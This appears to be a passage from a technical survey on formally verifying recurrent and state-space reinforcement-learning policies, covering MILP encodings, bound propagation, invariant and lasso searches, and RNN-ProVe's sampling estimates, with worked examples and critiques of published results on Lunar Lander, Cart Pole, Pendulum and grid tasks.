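The published algorithm needs a correction to check requirements that combine several numbers. It tests the inequality at only two corners of the final box, where the numbers are all at their lowest or all at their highest. Suppose the requirement is p − q ≤ ½ and the box lets p and q range from 0 to 1. The difference is 0 at both corners, so the algorithm would report a proof, even though p = 1 and q = 0 violates the requirement. A sound check of such an inequality uses the upper end of the range for numbers with positive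 coefficients and the lower end for those with negative ones. The mistake doesn't affect requirements that limit a single number, such as an angle.

### Adaptive splitting

Bounds that are too loose to prove the requirement can still make the exact search easier. If they show that a ReLU is always on or always off, the solver needs no yes-or-no variable for it. Hosseini and colleagues call this use of the bounds adaptive splitting.

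The small network has three ReLUs per step, or nine over three steps. Since x₁ + x₂ is never negative, one ReLU per step never switches on or off. Only the other six can switch, which reduces the number of possible on-off patterns from 512 to 64. Recursive MILP then computes that the largest possible value of z after three steps is 0, which proves the requirement that the boxes could not prove.

The complete method first tries bound propagation. If the result is "unknown", it passes the bounds to recursive MILP and lets the solver finish.

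### Ten steps of Lunar Lander

Hosseini and colleagues compared the three methods on Lunar Lander, with wind making the spacecraft's movement uncertain. The policy had two recurrent layers of 32 units, so ten steps involve 640 recurrent ReLUs. The requirement was that the lander should tilt less than a given angle after exactly t steps. They tried limits of 6, 9 and 18 degrees and stopped any calculation after 10,000 seconds. These are the times in seconds for the limit of 9 degrees:

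| Steps | Unrolling | Recursive MILP | Bound propagation, then recursive MILP with adaptive splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 210.5 | 13.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 437.1 | 27.1 | 14.1 |
| 4 | 1,724.6 | 55.0 | 37.4 |
| 5 | 7,972.0 | 80.4 | 49.6 |
| 6 | timeout | 99.7 | 72.3 |
| 7 | timeout | 159.9 | 99.2 |
| 8 | timeout | 393.9 | 287.4 |
| 9 | timeout | 946.8 | 475.7 |
| 10 | timeout | 2,241.2 | 553.3 |

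Unrolling took more than two hours for five steps and timed out at six steps for all three angles. Replacing it with recursive MILP gave the largest speedup, about a hundredfold at five steps. The recursive MILP timings come from a new implementation, since Hosseini and Lomuscio had published no experiments.

Bound propagation alone settled every case at one and two steps, in a tenth of a second or less. At three steps it settled only the 6-degree case, and beyond three steps the solver had to finish every case. The three-step result is puzzling because a proof that the tilt is below 6 degrees also proves that it is below 9 and 18.

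In Hosseini and colleagues' timings, the combined method, which uses adaptive splitting, was 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast as plain recursive MILP between four and eight steps, and 3.5 to 4 times as fast at ten. Their text describes a larger speed-up, of around an order of magnitude, at longer horizons.

From the seventh step on, each further step multiplied the running time of plain recursive MILP by about 2.4. At that rate, the running time would exceed the 10,000-second limit at the twelfth step. The standard version of the game simulates 50 steps per second, so a ten-step proof covers only a fifth of a second of the landing.

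### Several agents and nested requirements

Hosseini and colleagues also verified teams of two and four agents in Simple Spread, a task where agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding. Each agent observes the positions of all the agents and landmarks, and its policy has two recurrent layers of eight units. The agents could start anywhere in a square.

Both requirements concerned the first agent and used nested operators. One was that the agent comes close to a landmark within t steps and then stays close to one for t steps. The other was that, from each of the next t steps, the agent is close to a landmark within a further t steps. The tests used values of t up to 9, so the longest requirements refer to states 18 steps ahead. For four agents, 18 steps involve 1,152 recurrent ReLUs.

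The time grew almost exponentially with t for both team sizes. Bound propagation alone settled none of the cases. The solver had to handle all the agents at once because each agent's movements change what the others observe. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) discuss checking each agent separately, which would keep each problem smaller. They list the question of when such checks guarantee the whole team's safety as open.

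The reported answers for Simple Spread cannot all be right. According to the paper, the agents meet the "reach and stay" requirement but fail the "keep returning" one, but any run that meets the first also meets the second for the same t. If the agent stays near a landmark for t steps, starting within the first t, then every window of t steps that the second requirement examines overlaps with that stay. The labels may have been swapped, since the text lists the two requirements in the opposite order from the formulas. The growth in running time is the same either way.

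### Limiting the number of yes-or-no variables

Zhang and Xu let the user directly control the trade-off between speed and accuracy. They represent each reachable set as a hybrid zonotope, the set of points produced by a linear formula from two kinds of variables. Some variables can take any value between −1 and 1, others only −1 or 1, and linear equations may link them. The two-valued variables record whether each undetermined ReLU is on or off, so the representation can be exact.

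To keep the number of binary variables from growing at every step, the user sets a maximum. The method then replaces some of the undetermined ReLUs with a relaxation that needs no binary variable. For a ReLU with an input between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, the relaxation allows every point in the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Zhang and Xu rank the units by the area of this triangle, −lu/2, because a small triangle adds few input-output pairs that the ReLU cannot produce.

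The method can also work backwards from a set of unsafe states to calculate all the starting states that lead there after t steps, which helps an engineer find the cause of a failure. A recurrent network also models the environment, so a proof depends on the accuracy of this learned model.

### Encoding a state-space model

Hosseini and colleagues used only recurrent networks in their experiments with memory. The encoding of a state-space policy depends on whether its coefficients are fixed or selective.

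With fixed coefficients, each hidden number follows a rule such as

h′ = 0.9h + 0.1x.

The state update in a state-space layer with fixed decay factors is a linear equation, so it can go directly into a mixed-integer linear program. A layer with 32 hidden numbers adds 320 equations over ten steps and no yes-or-no variables, while a ReLU recurrent layer of the same size may add 320 yes-or-no variables. A complex decay factor with angle θ only adds a second linear equation for each hidden number at each step, because cos θ and sin θ are constants after training.

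Even when the memory update is linear, the functions around it can make verification difficult. A solver can encode ReLU networks exactly, but the models that Xie and Alanwar studied use SiLU, a smooth activation function, and a normalisation step that divides a vector by the typical size of its entries. A verifier has to approximate both.

In a selective model, the decay factor a varies with the observation, so the verifier has to approximate the product ah. The usual tool is the McCormick envelope, which introduces a new variable p for the product and limits it with four linear inequalities. If a lies between a₁ and a₂, and h between h₁ and h₂, they are

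p ≥ a₁h + h₁a − a₁h₁
p ≥ a₂h + h₂a − a₂h₂
p ≤ a₂h + h₁a − a₂h₁
p ≤ a₁h + h₂a − a₁h₂.

The true product always satisfies all four inequalities, so a proof remains valid. But other values can satisfy them too. Suppose a lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and h between −1 and 1. At a = 0.7 and h = 0, the product is 0, but the inequalities allow any value from −0.2 to 0.2. A counterexample from the solver may therefore describe a run the agent can never produce.

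The verifier can reduce the error by dividing the range of a into pieces and using a separate envelope for each. Four pieces reduce the error in the example from 0.2 to 0.05, but the solver then needs two yes-or-no variables to select a piece. If each of 32 hidden numbers has its own decay factor, this adds 640 such variables over ten steps, which equals the number of recurrent ReLUs in the Lunar Lander policy. If all 32 share one factor, 20 are enough. Mamba-2 shares decay rates, so it should be easier to encode than Mamba in this respect. The verifier also has to approximate the function that computes a from the observation, and any other products in the layer.

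Bound propagation can handle selective layers without such an encoding. Xie and Alanwar describe each interval by its centre and its radius, which is half its width. Let a have centre A and radius α, let h have centre c and radius r, and let the amount added at this step have centre B and radius β. The new interval for the state then has

centre Ac + B and radius (A + α)r + α|c| + β.

If a lies between 0.5 and 0.9, h lies between 1 and 3, and nothing is added, the formula gives an interval from 0.1 to 2.7. The exact range is 0.5 to 2.7, so the formula is slightly loose, but it needs only a few operations per number.

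A larger error can arise because the decay factor and the new input depend on the same observation. For example, if h and x both equal 1 and g lies between 0.1 and 0.5, the weighted average h′ = (1 − g)h + gx is always 1. If the verifier bounds the two terms separately, the first lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and the second between 0.1 and 0.5, so their sum appears to lie between 0.6 and 1.4. In a closed loop, the observation also depends on earlier actions, and therefore on earlier values of h. Separate intervals do not record this dependence.

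### The missing test on state-space agents

In 2025, Alsmann and Lange wrote that the formal verification of state-space models "remains largely unexplored". Later work has mostly dealt with given input sequences. Xie and Alanwar tested their bounds on sequence classifiers. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) applies interval bounds to a classifier with a fixed linear update. The method certifies a decision if the possible error in the output is smaller than the output's distance from the decision threshold.

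Closed-loop research still focuses on recurrent networks. Zhang and Xu's method is for ReLU recurrent networks, and *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* estimates how likely recurrent policies are to misbehave. Marzari and colleagues' table of methods includes none for state-space policies, but the table is incomplete, since it omits the method of Hosseini and colleagues. Even so, as of December 2026 there appears to be no published closed-loop verification of a trained state-space policy, even over a few steps.

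Some existing policies have a memory update that a solver can encode exactly. *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (2026) trained agents on simulated-robot tasks with either positions or velocities hidden. Some used a linear recurrent unit (LRU), a close relative of S5 with fixed complex decay factors. Across seven settings, the LRU agents had an average return of 832, against 843 for GRU agents. LRU agents whose recurrent part was left untrained still reached 792. The LRU agents would be a natural first test, provided the rest of the policy used ReLUs or a sound approximation.

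## Proving properties that must hold for ever

Proving that a property holds for the first ten steps of a run does not show that it holds at the eleventh, and checking more steps still leaves later ones unproven. A proof for runs of unlimited length needs an argument that covers all later steps at once. Unbounded verification is undecidable for recurrent agents, so no method can provide such an argument in every case. The available methods look for a set of states that no run can leave, a loop that a run can repeat, or a finite part of the run that settles the question.

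### Why a set of environment states is not enough

An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains every starting state and that no step can leave. If every state in the set is safe, the system stays safe for ever. For the memoryless tank policy, the levels from 2 to 8 form such a set. For an agent with memory, the set usually has to consist of joint states, each combining a state of the environment with a state of the agent's memory.

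For the policy that refills the tank to 4 units plus the latest outflow, the invariant had to keep the memory h between 1 and 2 units above the level x. Separate ranges for x (2 to 8) and h (3 to 10) would not be enough, because they allow x = 2 and h = 10, where the policy adds 10 units and the tank overflows.

A set of environment states can still be enough for a proof if no action the memory might cause leads out of the set. Hosseini and Lomuscio based an algorithm for "always" requirements on this idea. It collects all the actions the agent could take while the environment stays in a set C, then tests whether any of them, taken in any state in C, could lead out of C. If none can, the requirement holds for ever, but a failed test does not show whether the requirement holds.

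This test ignores which action the policy takes in which state, so it can fail even when the policy has no memory. The memoryless tank policy adds up to 3 units of water, and only when the level is below 6, but the test still combines a level of 9.5 with an inflow of 3 and finds an overflow. The test would succeed if the policy never added more than 1 unit, because at least 1 unit drains at every step.

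### Two searches for an invariant

Hosseini and colleagues search for invariants in the space of joint states. Their minimal search starts from the initial joint states and computes the reachable set one step at a time. If it reaches an unsafe state, it stops with a counterexample. When a step adds no new states, the union of the sets computed so far is an invariant, and the search stops with a proof.

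Suppose the tank with memory starts at a level of 8, with h between 9 and 10. These are the reachable values:

| Step | Memory h | Level x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 10 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 to 7 |
| 2 | 6 to 7 | 4 to 6 |
| 3 | 5 to 6 | 3 to 5 |
| 4 | 5 to 6 | 3 to 5 |

In every row, h is 1 to 2 units above x, and every pair that meets this condition is possible. Step 4 adds no new pairs, so the search ends, and the level can never rise above 8.

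The published algorithm checks the requirement only from step 1 onwards. If the requirement were "always below 7.5", the algorithm would return a proof even though the tank starts at 8. The verifier therefore has to check the starting states separately.

Such a search may never finish, even for a very simple safe system. Suppose a memory starts at h = 1, receives no input and follows h′ = 0.9h. Its values are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. Each value is new, so the set of reached values never stops growing, even though the interval from 0 to 1 is an invariant. A policy with a fading linear memory, such as a state-space model, can easily cause this problem. The verifier then has to try a set larger than the reachable one. For a linear memory with a fixed decay factor a and inputs of size at most ε, any interval from −c to c works if it contains the starting values and c is at least ε/(1 − a).

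The maximal search instead starts with every joint state in the state space, whether or not the agent can reach it, and computes the set of states the system can be in after one step, two steps and so on. If no step leads out of the state space, each set lies inside the one before. Once a set contains only safe states, every run is safe from that step on, and the verifier has to check only the earlier steps from the real starting states.

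The memoryless tank policy always meets the requirement "always below 8.5" when the state space is levels from 0 to 10 and the starting levels are 2 to 8. From anywhere in the state space, the level is between 1 and 9 after one step and between 2 and 8 after two, so the requirement holds from the second step onwards. It also holds before then, because the level starts between 2 and 8 and is between 3 and 7 after one step.

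When the policy has a hidden state, the maximal search also has to explore states whose memory contents no history could produce. In the tank with memory, one such state is x = 0, h = 12, from which the policy adds 16 units.

Both searches can use boxes, but if a box contains an unsafe state, the result is only "unknown". With exact sets, it is difficult to test whether the minimal search has finished, because the verifier must show that every joint state reachable in t steps can also be reached in fewer. This is harder than using a solver to find one bad run.

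### Guessing the form of an invariant

Jacoby and colleagues avoid computing reachable sets. They assume that each memory unit m stays between two straight lines that start at zero, so that at step t

α(t − 1) ≤ m ≤ β(t − 1),

and they search for values of α and β that work. To test a guess, they replace the memory unit with an ordinary input to the network and add the time t as another input. The result is a feed-forward network only slightly larger than the original, whatever the number of steps.

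An existing verifier for feed-forward networks then checks whether bounds that hold at step t also hold at step t + 1, and whether the bounds imply the requirement. The algorithm loosens the bounds if the first check fails and tightens them if the second fails. For a single memory unit, it finds the best slope by repeatedly halving the range of candidates.

In a small example, the memory starts at zero and is updated by m′ = ReLU(m + x), with inputs x between −3 and 3. The question is whether the output, which equals m′, can reach 16 within five steps. Before step t, the memory satisfies m ≤ 3(t − 1). This bound holds at the first step, when m is zero, and continues to hold because adding an input of at most 3 gives at most 3t. At the fifth step, m is therefore at most 12 and the output at most 15, so the output cannot reach 16 within five steps.

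Several units in one layer make the search harder because their bounds depend on each other. Suppose the next value of m₁ is ReLU(m₁ + m₂ − x), with the same inputs. If m₂ stays at zero, the bound m₁ ≤ 8(t − 1) holds, since the next value is at most 8(t − 1) + 3, which is less than 8t. But if m₂ can grow by 2 per step, the next value may be as high as 10(t − 1) + 3. This exceeds 8t from the fourth step on, so the bound on m₁ fails. Jacoby and colleagues therefore use a mixed-integer program to choose starting values for all the slopes in a layer together.

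They tested the method on six networks that identify speakers from voice recordings. Each had about 220 neurons, with one or two recurrent layers of 2, 4 or 8 memory units. They chose 25 inputs, each repeated at every step, and allowed each number in the input to vary by up to 0.01. They then checked whether the runner-up speaker could overtake the network's first choice after each number of steps from 2 to 20, for a total of 2,850 queries.

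The method proved that the decision was safe in 1,919 cases, or 67%, and was inconclusive for the other 931. The median time was 5.39 seconds and the longest was 5,701. On a smaller network, it completed a proof for 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool of Akintunde and colleagues had not finished after 24 hours.

These proofs cover a fixed number of steps on given inputs, rather than an agent in a closed loop. The method belongs with unbounded verification because it uses induction, but its bounds generally widen for ever. Jacoby and colleagues found that it proved fewer cases for longer sequences because the bounds kept growing while the real values usually grew little.

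For a memory that fades, a constant bound can prove a limit that holds for ever, while a bound that grows linearly from zero cannot. Suppose h starts at 0 when t = 1 and is updated at each step by h′ = 0.9h + 0.1x, with x between 0 and 3. The best linear upper bound that starts at zero is 0.3(t − 1), which reaches 30 after 100 steps and keeps growing. The constant bound h ≤ 3 holds at every step by induction, because if h is at most 3, its next value is at most 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.

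### When a run has really looped

To refute "eventually at the goal", a verifier has to show that some run never gets there. A lasso is a finite description of such a run, in which the agent and environment reach a joint state and later return to it without ever reaching the goal. The agent will then act as it did before, and the environment can make the same choices again, so the loop can repeat for ever.

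A repeated environment state alone does not prove that an agent can loop for ever. A patrol robot might count its laps of a building and go to its charger after the third. After the first lap, it is back at its starting corner. A verifier that compared only positions would wrongly report that the robot could circle for ever and never charge. The joint state of position and memory has not repeated, because the count has changed from 0 to 1.

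The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a robot is stuck in a corner while its memory h starts at 1 and fades by h′ = 0.9h at each step. The robot will never reach its goal, but in exact arithmetic no joint state ever repeats, so there is no lasso. On a real computer, rounding eventually makes the memory repeat, but only after hundreds of steps. An invariant can prove the failure without waiting for a repeat. If the robot stays stuck for every h from 0 to 1, it can never leave the set "in the corner, with h between 0 and 1", which does not contain the goal.

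### Two runs that meet

The lasso search of Hosseini and colleagues computes the set of joint states that the system can reach at each step without having met the goal. If two of these sets share a joint state, it reports that "eventually at the goal" is false. But two different runs can pass through the same state at different times, so a shared state does not prove that any single run returns to it.

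Suppose a system can start in state a or state b. From a it goes to s, from b it goes to c and then to s, and from s it goes to the goal.

| Step | Run from a | Run from b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | b |
| 1 | s | c |
| 2 | goal | s |
| 3 | – | goal |

The set for step 1 contains s and c, and the set for step 2 contains s. Because both sets contain s, the algorithm reports a failure, although every run reaches the goal. The paper's proof assumes that a shared joint state must occur twice on one run, but no run here visits s twice. Including the hidden state does not repair the proof, since a, b, c and s may already be joint states.

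The same thing happens in the tank. From starting levels of 2 to 8, the memoryless policy brings every run to 5 or lower within three steps. The runs still above 5 have levels of up to 8 at the start and up to 7 after one step. These ranges overlap. A level of 6.5, for instance, is both a possible starting level and a level the tank can reach from 8. The test therefore wrongly refutes the requirement at the first step. Such an overlap can occur in any system that starts from a range of states. A large hidden state makes it less likely, because all the hidden numbers have to match too.

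Hosseini and colleagues warn against using boxes in this search, because boxes can overlap even when the exact sets do not. Exact sets are not enough either. The repeat has to lie on one run, which the verifier can require by writing out a single run and adding the equations

xₜ = xₛ and hₜ = hₛ

for some earlier step s, together with the condition that the run has not met the goal. Recursive MILP already has variables for every step, so this adds only equations and a choice of s.

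Zhang and Xu keep part of the necessary information in what they call state-pair sets. Each pair contains the first state of a run and the state t steps later in that run. If the two states are equal, the run has actually returned to its start. To prove a loop in a system with memory, however, the pair would also have to include the hidden states, because the networks' memory starts at zero and may have changed by the time the visible state returns.

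### What each method can settle

A verifier can sometimes answer an unbounded question by examining a fixed number of steps. For example, "eventually at the goal" holds if every run reaches the goal within 20 steps, and "always safe" fails if any run becomes unsafe within 20 steps. Hosseini and colleagues call this bounded-path model checking.

Their version of LTL also has an operator called *release*. "ψ releases φ" means that φ must hold up to and including the first step at which ψ holds, and must hold for ever if ψ never does. For example, a pump may have to stay on until someone presses a release button, even if no one ever does. With *until*, ψ must eventually hold.

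The table follows Hosseini and colleagues' table, except that it omits lassos as a way to refute a release requirement. Each method works in some cases and returns "unknown" in others.

| Requirement | Methods that can prove it | Methods that can refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Always φ | invariant | bounded path |
| Eventually φ | bounded path | lasso, invariant |
| ψ until φ | bounded path | bounded path, lasso, invariant |
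| ψ releases φ | bounded path, invariant | bounded path |

An invariant refutes "eventually φ" by proving that φ is always false. This proves more than necessary, because the invariant shows that every run is bad when one bad run would refute the requirement. The verifier can make the task easier by choosing a single starting state and looking for an invariant that contains only the runs from that state.

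The argument for refuting a release requirement with a lasso relies on a run in which ψ never holds and a failure of φ that may come from a different run. Suppose nobody presses the button in one run and the pump stays on for ever, while in another someone presses it at once and the pump then stops. Both runs meet the requirement, but combining the missing press from the first with the stopped pump from the second would wrongly refute it. No lasso is needed, because a real violation appears after finitely many steps, when φ fails before ψ has held.

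Hardware verification has similar gaps. According to *Let a Neural Network be Your Invariant*, bounded model checking scales well but only checks executions up to a finite depth. IC3, a later family of algorithms, can prove safety for executions of any length but falls short on liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens.

### Cart Pole: always balanced

Hosseini and colleagues tried their invariant search on Cart Pole. The agent sees the cart's position and the pole's angle but not their velocities, and it pushes the cart left or right at each step. The cart starts at the centre with the pole upright. The requirement was that the angle always stay within a given limit and the cart always stay within 1 unit of the centre. (As printed, the formula limits the angle on one side only.)

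They trained three recurrent policies, searched to a depth of at most 9 steps and stopped any calculation that reached 10,000 seconds. The table shows times in seconds and, in brackets, the depth at which the search ended.

| Policy | 4.5° | 6° | 9° | 18° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 16 units | refuted, 2.7 (2) | refuted, 2.3 (1) | refuted, 2.0 (1) | refuted, 2.3 (1) |
| One layer of 32 units | proved, 41.3 (3) | timeout (9) | no proof, 7,571.2 (8) | timeout (9) |
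| Two layers of 16 units | proved, 9.8 (1) | proved, 5.3 (1) | proved, 9.3 (1) | proved, 11.7 (2) |

The exact solver settled every case that has an answer. The two policies with 32 units in total gave very different results, so memory size alone does not determine how hard the proof is. The reported conclusion for the two-layer policy is that the pole stays balanced for ever.

But the entries conflict. A proof for 4.5° is also a proof for 6°, 9° and 18°, yet the 32-unit policy has a proof only for the tightest limit. Its minimal invariant does not depend on the limit, so the same search should have found it at depth 3 in the other columns. At 9°, the search ended at depth 8 without an invariant, which under the algorithm's rules would mean it had found a violation. In the 16-unit row, a run that breaks the 6° requirement at step 1 also breaks the 4.5° requirement at step 1, but the table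 puts the 4.5° violation at step 2.

The two-layer results are also hard to explain. The first three come from the maximal search at depth 1, where the printed algorithm tests whether the whole state space meets the requirement. The whole state space cannot meet it, because it includes carts up to 4.8 units from the centre and the requirement allows only 1. Testing one step later would not help, since a cart standing still at 4 units cannot get back within 1 unit in one step. The search may have used a smaller state space than the paper describes. The method is sound if the verifier also checks the starting states, but this table is weak evidence of how well it works on trained agents.

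### Pendulum: eventually upright

For an "eventually" requirement, Hosseini and colleagues used a pendulum that starts in an uncertain position. The agent sees the horizontal and vertical position of the free end and applies a torque between −2 and 2. The free end had to reach a height of at least 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99 at some point, where 1 is upright, but it did not have to stay there.

The searches went at most 20 steps deep. These are the times in seconds. The number in brackets is the step at which the requirement failed or, if it did not fail, the depth of the lasso search.

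| Policy | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 10 units | 60 (15) | 32 (13) | 86 (19) | 183 (20) |
| One layer of 20 units | 2,156 (19) | 6,903 (20) | 5,314 (20) | 6,012 (20) |
| Two layers of 10 units | 8,626 (18) | timeout (20) | timeout (20) | timeout (20) |

Increasing the single layer from 10 to 20 units multiplied the time by between 33 and 216. Bound propagation alone settled none of the cases. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the 10-unit policy performed worst of the three. The three timeouts leave their requirements undecided.

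The proofs in this experiment are more trustworthy than the refutations. The proofs use bounded paths, so the faulty lasso test does not affect them. The refutations rely on that test, and because the pendulum starts from a range of positions, two runs could reach the same state without either looping. Confirming the refutations would require repeating the search with both joint states on one run.

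A bounded-path check to a depth of twenty steps covers only one second of the standard pendulum simulation. If an agent needs longer than that to swing the pendulum up, the check cannot prove that it succeeds.

### From the model to the real environment

The dynamics of both environments involve sines and cosines, which Hosseini and colleagues replaced with piecewise-linear approximations. As with a one-step proof, the results apply to the original simulations only if the approximation includes everything the original can do. They apply to a physical pendulum only if the simulation is also accurate.

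A very precise approximation is not enough for a proof that has to hold for ever. Suppose the real rule is x′ = 1.001x and the model uses x′ = 0.999x. The error in one step is tiny, and the interval from −1 to 1 is an invariant of the model. But a real run that starts at 0.5 leaves the interval after 694 steps. A proof covering only ten steps, with a reasonable safety margin, would still hold despite this error.

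A sound model that approximates sin θ by θ has to include the approximation error. Within Cart Pole's range of 24° on either side, sin θ differs from θ, in radians, by less than 0.0122. The verifier can therefore allow sin θ to take any value between θ − 0.0122 and θ + 0.0122. An invariant that holds for all these values also holds for the real sine, but it is harder to find because the set of possible next states is larger.

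A refutation found in the enlarged model must be checked against the original, where the same run may be impossible. For "always" requirements, an engineer can replay the agent's run in the original simulation and see whether it becomes unsafe. A lasso is harder to confirm by replay, because a small difference in the dynamics can prevent an exact return to the earlier joint state. The real run may then leave the loop and eventually reach the goal.

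## Which hidden states can really occur

A verifier can reject a safe agent because of memory contents that the agent could never have. A hidden state is feasible if some real history of interaction can produce it. Feasibility also depends on the state of the environment. The tank policy that stores the level after filling can hold h = 6.5 when the reading is 5, but not when it is 2.

### Combinations that no history produces

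Suppose a robot's network has two hidden numbers. It stores (1, 0) if the last wall the robot touched was on its left and (0, 1) if that wall was on its right. When the robot meets an obstacle, it turns away from the stored wall, unless the two numbers add up to more than 1.5, in which case it drives straight ahead. No history of wall contacts produces such a sum, so the robot never hits the obstacle.

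A box lets each number range from 0 to 1, so it contains (1, 1), where the robot drives into the obstacle. The verifier therefore raises a false alarm. Tighter bounds on each number would not help, because this is already the smallest box that contains both real states. The states that cause a crash fill one eighth of the box, so an engineer who tested random points in it would find a violation rate of 12.5%, even though the robot never crashes.

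Such false alarms are hard to rule out because, as Marzari and colleagues note in their survey, verifiers lack a "feasibility oracle", a test of whether an agent can actually have a given hidden state.

### Learning a test for feasibility

Luca Marzari and Enrico Marchesini try to learn such a test from data in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, RNN-ProVe, estimates what share of the feasible hidden states leads to a bad action in a given situation. It has five steps:

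1. While the agent trains, record pairs of environment state and hidden state.
2. Train a classifier, itself a small neural network, to judge whether a hidden state is feasible in a given environment state.
3. Choose an environment state to check, and draw random hidden states from the whole box. For a GRU that starts at zero, every hidden number stays between −1 and 1, so the box is known in advance.
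4. Discard the samples that the classifier judges infeasible.
5. Give each remaining hidden state to the policy, together with the observation for the chosen environment state, and count the bad actions. The estimate is their number divided by the number of accepted samples.

The first step needs the environment's full state, which a simulator can supply even if the agent never sees it. For a team of cooperating agents, the method checks each agent separately and reports the highest share.

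The paper describes how it collects feasible training examples but not where the infeasible ones come from. Without this information, the classifier's accuracy means little, because a classifier trained only on feasible examples could get a perfect score by accepting everything.

The other problem is that the policy's weights change during training, so recorded hidden states can be out of date. Take a memory with the update h′ = uh + x that receives an input of 1 and then two zeros. It ends at 0.25 if u is 0.5, but at 0.81 if u has since risen to 0.9. The finished network may never produce the recorded value of 0.25. *Acme* (2020), which describes a software framework for reinforcement learning, calls such outdated values stale recurrent states. Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues found in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* that they also affect the training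 of agents that learn from stored sequences. For verification, a simple remedy is to run the recorded observations through the finished network and store the new hidden states.

### Counting violations

RNN-ProVe estimates the share of violations because counting them exactly is infeasible for all but small networks. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) studies the same question for feed-forward networks. Its exact method uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a region of inputs contains any violations, and then whether it contains any non-violating inputs. If it contains both, the method cuts the region in half and repeats the checks on each part. On a toy network with two inputs, each rounded to two decimal places, it found 8,951 violations among 10,201 possible input pairs.

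The number of regions can grow exponentially. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues proved that the counting problem is #P-complete, where #P is the class of problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem. Counting the violating hidden states of a recurrent policy is also #P-hard, because at a single step with a fixed observation, the policy is an ordinary feed-forward function of the hidden state. This argument assumes that every hidden state is feasible, so the problem would stay hard even with a perfect feasibility test.

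Sampling avoids the exact count. If p is the true share of violations and p̂ the share among N independent samples, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²).

To keep this probability below δ, it is enough to take

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

An error of ε = 0.02 and a failure probability of δ = 0.0005 require 10,368 samples, which is ln 4,000 (about 8.294) divided by 0.0008. The formula does not include the number of hidden units, so sampling remains practical for large memories. However, reducing the error to 0.0002 would take more than 100 million samples.

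RNN-ProVe's stated error is the sum of the sampling error, the classifier's error rate on test examples, and a margin to account for the finite test set. In the paper's example, these are 2%, 1% and 2%, for a total of 5% at 99.9% confidence.

Hoeffding's inequality also gives a looser bound than necessary when violations are rare. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is computed from the exact binomial distribution (*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, 2024). If none of the 10,368 samples is a violation, this interval gives an upper bound of 0.08% on the true share of violations, compared with 2% from Hoeffding's inequality.

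### Grid worlds and box pushing

Marzari and Marchesini tested GRU policies on two kinds of task. In the first, an agent sees only the neighbouring cells as it crosses a grid in which about a fifth of the cells are obstacles. It must not choose a move that leads to a collision. In the second, two agents must push a box together, and each should choose to push when it stands in front of the box.

RNN-ProVe was compared with an exact method based on linear bounds, adapted to use the same classifier, and with sampling without any filter. The table shows the average share of violations over ten trained policies per task. The RNN-ProVe results use a million samples and have a stated confidence of 99%.

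| Task | GRU units | Exact method | Unfiltered sampling | RNN-ProVe | Stated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.43% (216 s) | 23.87% | 1.42% (0.03 s) | 1.0% |
| Navigation, 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.01% (1,051 s) | 21.24% | 13.37% (0.02 s) | 1.05% |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 | 12 | timeout (45 min) | 4.94% | 0.79% (0.02 s) | 2.61% |
| Box pushing, 10 × 10 | 16 | – | – | 1.18% (0.02 s) | 1.76% |
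| Box pushing, 20 × 20 | 32 | – | – | 1.73% (0.05 s) | 2.12% |

On the smallest grid, sampling without the filter yields about 17 times as many violations as RNN-ProVe, mostly from hidden states that the classifier rejects. The running times evidently exclude training the classifier, but the exact method still scales far worse.

In the 8 × 8 grid, the violations were concentrated in particular cells near obstacles, although the agents had earned good returns in training. These agents can see the obstacle next to them, so a memoryless policy could avoid it. The violations occur when the contents of memory lead the agent into an obstacle it can see.

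For the largest grid and both box-pushing tasks, the stated error is larger than the estimate, so these results are compatible with no violations.

### What the error bound assumes

The stated error is too optimistic when the classifier accepts only a small share of the samples, because that figure includes just one percentage point of uncertainty for a classifier that is wrong 1% of the time. Suppose the classifier accepts 120,000 of a million samples and misjudges 10,000 of the million. If all the mistakes are infeasible states that it accepted, one in twelve accepted samples is wrong.

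The mismatch arises because the paper's formal definition and the table use different denominators. The definition divides the violating volume by the volume of the whole box, so a 1% classification error changes the result by at most one percentage point. But the table divides by the accepted samples only. In the 4 × 4 grid, 1.42% of the accepted samples is 0.18% of all samples.

This matters a great deal for the 16 × 16 grid, where the classifier's error rate was 1.64%, or 16,400 samples per million. It accepted 127,015 of the million samples, and about 1,000 of those were violations. If all 1,000 were wrongly accepted, the true share of violations among feasible states is zero. If the classifier instead wrongly rejected 16,400 feasible, violating states, the true share is about 12%. The stated error of 2.61% covers only a small part of this range. On the 4 × 4 grid, the error rate was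 only 0.03%, and the same calculation gives a range from 1.2% to 1.7%, well within the stated error.

Even these ranges are valid only if the classifier's error rate on its test examples also holds for random points in the box, and there is a strong reason to doubt that it does. All the tasks have discrete states, actions and observations, so there are only countably many finite histories, each producing one hidden state. In exact arithmetic, the feasible hidden states therefore have zero volume, and a random point in the box is feasible with probability zero. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) uses the fact that a language model's possible prompts are also countable to prove that adding a steering vector to the model's internal activations almost surely produces a state that no prompt can produce.

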